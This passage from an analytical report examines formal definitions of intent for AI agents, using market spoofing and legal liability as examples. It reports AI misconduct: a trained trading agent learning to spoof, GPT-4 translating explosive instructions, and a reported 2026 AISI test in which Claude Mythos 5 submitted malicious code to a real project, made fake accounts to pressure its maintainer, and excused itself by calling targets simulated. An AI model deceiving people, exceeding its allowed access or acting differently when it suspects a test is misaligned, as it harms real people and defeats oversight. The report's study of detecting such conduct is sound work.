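*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) formalizes this idea. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would not have taken the action had the action not affected that outcome. This rough version fails when an agent has two reasons to act, each sufficient on its own. For example, Louis plants a bomb to kill both Rufus and Sibella, but he would have planted it to kill either one. Neither death passes the test, because he would still have acted to cause the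 other. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore look for the smallest set of outcomes that, if certain to happen anyway, would leave Louis no reason to act. That set contains both deaths, so he intends both.

Whether an outcome is intended also depends on the alternatives. In another of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He intends both outcomes if the alternative is not working, but only to impress her if the alternative is a different job at the same pay. Likewise, an agent that buys chairs from Alder intends to get chairs if the alternative is to buy nothing, but getting chairs can't be its reason for choosing Alder if the alternative is to buy the same chairs from Birch for less. A dominance test is useful because it identifies the alternative that makes the choice puzzling. But Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner assume that the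 agent maximizes its expected payoff, so their definition can't be used to tell a purpose from a mistake.

The older definition also counts an outcome as intended only if it is the best one the agent thought possible. This gives the right answer for a surgeon who attempts a risky operation and loses the patient, since the surgeon intended a cure. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024), which also introduced the garage example, gives a counterexample. A video app's program shows addictive clips to keep a user watching. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which is the best result for the program, although the program can't cause it. Under the older definition, the program intends the user to keep watching only in the case where the user falls asleep.

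Ward and colleagues propose that an agent intends an outcome of its action if another action would be just as good were it guaranteed to cause the same outcome. For example, a program intends for an awake user to watch what it shows, but it doesn't intend for a sleeping user to "watch", because that happens whatever it shows.

Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, starts from criminal law. A person directly intends a result they aim for, even if they will probably fail, like an assassin who shoots from very far away. They also directly intend the means they use to achieve it. An English court held that a man who bribed a mayor in order to expose corruption had still intended to corrupt him. Oblique intent covers side effects that a person knows are practically certain. Someone who blows up a plane for the insurance money obliquely intends the passengers' deaths.

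Ashton expects algorithms to do harm more often as a side effect than as an aim. Oblique intent should also be easier to prove, because a court doesn't have to identify the agent's aim. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021) gives formal definitions that don't require knowing the agent's payoffs. An overseer might use them to show that an agent knowingly overpaid for chairs, without having to find out why it did. However, some learning algorithms learn which actions earn reward without predicting what those actions will cause, so they may not have the knowledge that oblique intent requires.

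### The test applied to a spoofing program

The invented spoofer at the start of this report wanted to buy 10 contracts at $10.00 and posted false offers to sell 400. Suppose a program does the same, saving $300 if the real order fills and losing $20 on average because someone might take the false offers. To apply Ward and colleagues' definition, we compare posting the false offers with placing only the real order, and guarantee one outcome at a time.

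| What the program does | What we guarantee | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Posts the false offers | Nothing | $280 |
| Places only the real order | Nothing | $0 |
| Places only the real order | The real order fills | $300 |
| Places only the real order | Alarmed buyers withdraw | $300 |
| Places only the real order | The exchange handles 400 contracts' worth of extra orders | $0 |

If the real order were sure to fill, the program would do better without the false offers, so it posts them to get the fill. It also intends the alarm, which is a means to the fill. The extra work for the exchange is a side effect.

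The American ban instead concerns the intent to cancel. To test for that intent, we compare canceling the false offers with leaving them in the book. Leaving them would be just as good if nobody could ever take them, so the program cancels to keep them from trading. It intends this whenever someone would otherwise have taken them. A wheat farmer who withdraws an offer after a bad harvest forecast also intends it not to trade, but only when the forecast is bad. The definition therefore reproduces the courts' distinction between a spoofer and a trader with a conditional plan.

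An overseer who doesn't know the program's payoffs can use Ward and colleagues' behavioral version of the test, which fixes an outcome and checks whether the behavior changes. In a simulated market where the small order always fills, a spoofing agent should stop posting large orders. An honest dealer who is willing to make either trade but needs only one should also stop. To tell them apart, the overseer can run another simulation in which a buyer immediately fills any large order. The dealer will keep posting large orders, but the spoofer will stop.

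Ward and colleagues prove that the behavioral test agrees with their definition if the agent responds optimally to every change and changes its behavior only when it gains by doing so. Real models don't meet this condition exactly. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 when a user asked it to, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 intended to teach the user to make explosives. But the added sentence may have alerted the model to what the text was about, or made it more cautious. A tester who changes a prompt to fix an outcome can easily change the agent's beliefs or goals as well.

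The test can also miss a simple program that posts false orders on a timetable, whatever happens in the market. The program behaves the same way even when the small order is sure to fill, so the test doesn't detect the intent, which in this case is the programmer's.

### A trading system that learns to spoof

Suppose a firm trains a trading agent by rewarding it for profit, and the agent learns to place large orders and cancel them. The firm never asked for this and doesn't know about it. The agent may meet every definition of intent above, but it can't commit an offense because it isn't a legal person. The firm can commit one, but it didn't intend to cancel the orders. Ashton points out that the firm can't be an accessory either, since that requires someone else to have committed the crime.

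For many offenses, a court could establish that someone did something harmful without finding intent, but it can't do so for spoofing.

A court can ask what the programmer of a fixed program knew, but that question is much less useful for an agent that learned its strategy after the programmer had finished. Ashton describes *Quoine v B2C2*, a case in Singapore about a cryptocurrency exchange whose software had lost access to market data. A trading firm's program then made trades at about 250 times the going rate, a price its programmer had set nine months earlier for use when market data was missing. The exchange canceled the trades, arguing that they rested on a mistake. The court reasoned that a deterministic program always gives the same output for the same input, so it considered what the programmer knew when writing it. Nobody proved that the programmer had known traders would accept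 the price only by mistake, and the exchange's argument failed.

If the firm notices the pattern and keeps the agent running, a court may infer that it wants the cancellations. Courts also sometimes treat deliberately avoiding knowledge as equivalent to having it. Neither argument would apply to a firm that had no reason to suspect anything.

### Objective standards instead of intent

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue that current AI agents don't have intentions in the way that humans do, and that the people and companies using them should be held responsible. They say the law should, where necessary, presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. For offenses that require purpose, knowledge or recklessness in a human, liability should depend on whether the people who designed, maintained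 and deployed the program took reasonable care.

Ayres and Balkin's main argument is that the law requires proof of a guilty mind largely to protect human liberty, and software has no liberty to protect. People who could be punished for honest mistakes might avoid saying or doing valuable things, but software doesn't censor itself out of fear. They add that nobody should get a lighter duty by replacing a human agent with an AI one.

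This argument is weaker in financial markets, because fear of liability would still affect the firms that run the software. The presumption about foreseeable consequences would also be too broad if courts applied it to spoofing. An honest market maker's program foreseeably cancels nearly all its orders, so a court that presumed it intended those cancellations from the start would treat it as a spoofer.

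The standard of reasonable care is more promising. A court could ask whether the firm tested its agent for spoofing before using it, monitored its fill rates and stopped it when they looked wrong. The court could answer those questions from the firm's records and its employees' testimony. The American ban requires intent, however, so Congress would have to change the law before a court could find a firm liable for spoofing through carelessness.

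*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article about AI agents that injure people, argues that a developer shouldn't escape a negligence claim merely because its agent caused harm through a new or obscure chain of events. In the trading example, the firm didn't need to foresee the particular pattern of orders. Spoofing is a well-known way to profit, so the firm should expect that an agent rewarded only for profit might learn to spoof.

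Lawmakers could also define the wrong by how it affects other people. *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) defines an incentive to deceive without referring to beliefs or intentions. Roughly, an agent has this incentive if it gains by influencing someone's choice, but only because that person doesn't know a fact that would have changed the choice. For the spoofer, that fact is its rule for canceling orders, since other traders would ignore the false offers if they could see the rule. But the definition also covers withholding information, so a law based on it would need an exception for iceberg orders, which show only part of their size.

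Gervais and Nay (2026) propose in *The Phantom Agent* that courts weigh several factors to decide whether to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, without making the system a legal person. The law firm Jones Walker explains that responsibility could then fall on developers, deployers or users. In the trading example, a court could attribute the agent's intent to cancel to the firm that runs it. The results of tests like Ward and colleagues', including any errors, would then matter in court.

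### Reasoning traces and replays

The designer of Michael Coscia's program could testify about what Coscia had asked for. Nobody can explain a trained model's behavior in the same way, because its developers choose the training data and rewards but don't write the resulting rules. Training records still help prove that a developer was careless if they show that it rewarded profit and never penalized false orders, even when they don't explain a particular trade.

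To learn why an agent acted as it did, investigators can read the reasoning it wrote beforehand and run the agent again. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) did both after an incident in its hacking tests in July 2026. Its security team had noticed unusual data transfers out of its systems, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. In 122 attempts at two challenges, AISI found 19 instances of agents taking unsanctioned action on the live internet, according to a technical report quoted by the blogger Simon Willison. In the worst case, described by AISI (2026), Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts in a failed attempt to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

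The agent's written reasoning contained a possible excuse. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the agent thought the code-sharing site GitHub was probably "genuinely real" but seems to have concluded that the developers were part of the test. Beliefs like this matter to intent. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a man who, on his way to kill his uncle, accidentally runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. He wanted his uncle dead, but he didn't intend to kill him that way. Similarly, an agent that believes its target is fictional doesn't intend to harm a real person.

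A court can cross-examine a human who offers such an excuse, but it can't put them back in the same situation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, came close to this by running Mythos 5 in simulated copies of the test. The model again often concluded that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. These problems were especially prominent in Mythos 5, but the researchers found similar ones in other companies' models.

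This is evidence against the excuse. If the model had attacked only because it thought its targets were fictional, it should rarely have attacked where it could tell that real people would be harmed. But the direct question may have prompted it to consider a harm it hadn't considered during the attack. Even if the excuse was false, the model may not have wanted to hurt anyone. It needed the maintainer to accept the code, so in Ashton's terms it directly intended to deceive the maintainer as a means to its task. Any damage to the project's users would have been a side effect. Another replay could test this by giving the model the data it was supposed to retrieve. If the attacks stopped, they were probably a way of getting the data.

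Unlike the original incident, replays have the weakness that the people in them are simulated. A model that says so is right, and it may not believe a researcher who tells it otherwise. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating harmful behavior as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behavior is harder to interpret. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether they were better trained or recognized a test.

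A few harmless replays don't clear a model either. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 original runs, or 21 percent. If each replay had the same chance of an unsanctioned action, five replays would all look harmless 31 percent of the time, and twenty would less than 1 percent of the time. Even a thousand replays would show only what the model tends to do, and a court may need to know why it acted as it did in one particular run. Investigators also need the same model version, instructions and tools, so developers should preserve all three after an incident.

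Stored records can help show how common a behavior is. After four incidents in its own hacking tests, Anthropic filtered its transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. The review found the four known incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. Investigators never have such a complete record of a human trader's conduct. But finding four known incidents again is only weak evidence of how many unknown ones the search would miss.

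### How sure to be before acting

An overseer doesn't need the same certainty to read an agent's logs as a court needs to convict someone. Let p be the probability that the suspicion is correct, F the cost of responding if it is wrong, and B the cost of failing to respond if it is right. Responding is worthwhile on average if pB > (1 − p)F, which means that p must be greater than

F / (F + B).

Suppose a vendor runs a purchasing agent for 1,000 offices and suspects that it favors Alder. If it does, each office overpays by $20 a week, or $20,000 a week in total and $1 million in a 50-week year. Reviewing the logs costs $200 and would expose the problem a week earlier. Pausing the agent for a week costs $5,000 in staff time. Replacing the model costs $400,000 and would prevent a year of overpayments. For each response, B is the overpayment prevented minus its cost.

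| Response | F | B | Threshold for p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review the logs | $200 | $19,800 | 1% |
| Pause the agent for a week | $5,000 | $15,000 | 25% |
| Withdraw the model and replace it | $400,000 | $600,000 | 40% |
| Make the developer pay $1 million in compensation | $1 million | $1 million | 50% |
| Convict a person of fraud | Ten times B | B | 91% |

The compensation threshold matches the civil standard of proof because either error leaves the wrong party with a $1 million loss. The last row assumes that convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one. The law doesn't define reasonable doubt as a percentage, but the threshold in that row shows roughly how much stronger the evidence should be for a conviction than for compensation.

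In the last two rows, the suspicion is about a person or company rather than the agent. A vendor that secretly told its agent to favor Alder is at fault even if the agent has no intentions. A careful developer whose model learned this preference by accident may not be at fault, even if replays prove beyond doubt that the model has it. Evidence strong enough to justify withdrawing a model therefore may not be enough to hold its developer liable.

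If 8 percent of a screen's flags are correct, as in the earlier base-rate example, the vendor should review every flagged agent but not pause them all. To raise the probability that a flagged agent has a hidden objective from 8 to 25 percent, the vendor needs new evidence that is about four times as likely if the agent has one as if it doesn't. To reach 40 percent, it needs evidence that is about eight times as likely. Swapping the sellers' names and rerunning the purchases might provide enough evidence to reach either level.

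The thresholds also depend on how much harm the agent could do. If it could do $5 million of damage in a week, the same $5,000 pause would be worthwhile at a probability of 0.1 percent. An overseer can therefore cut off an agent that may be attacking real people before anyone knows what it believed about them. According to Anthropic, AISI no longer enables internet access by default in its hacking tests. At a threshold of 0.1 percent, nearly all pauses may be unnecessary, so nobody should treat a pause as evidence that the agent or its developer did something wrong.
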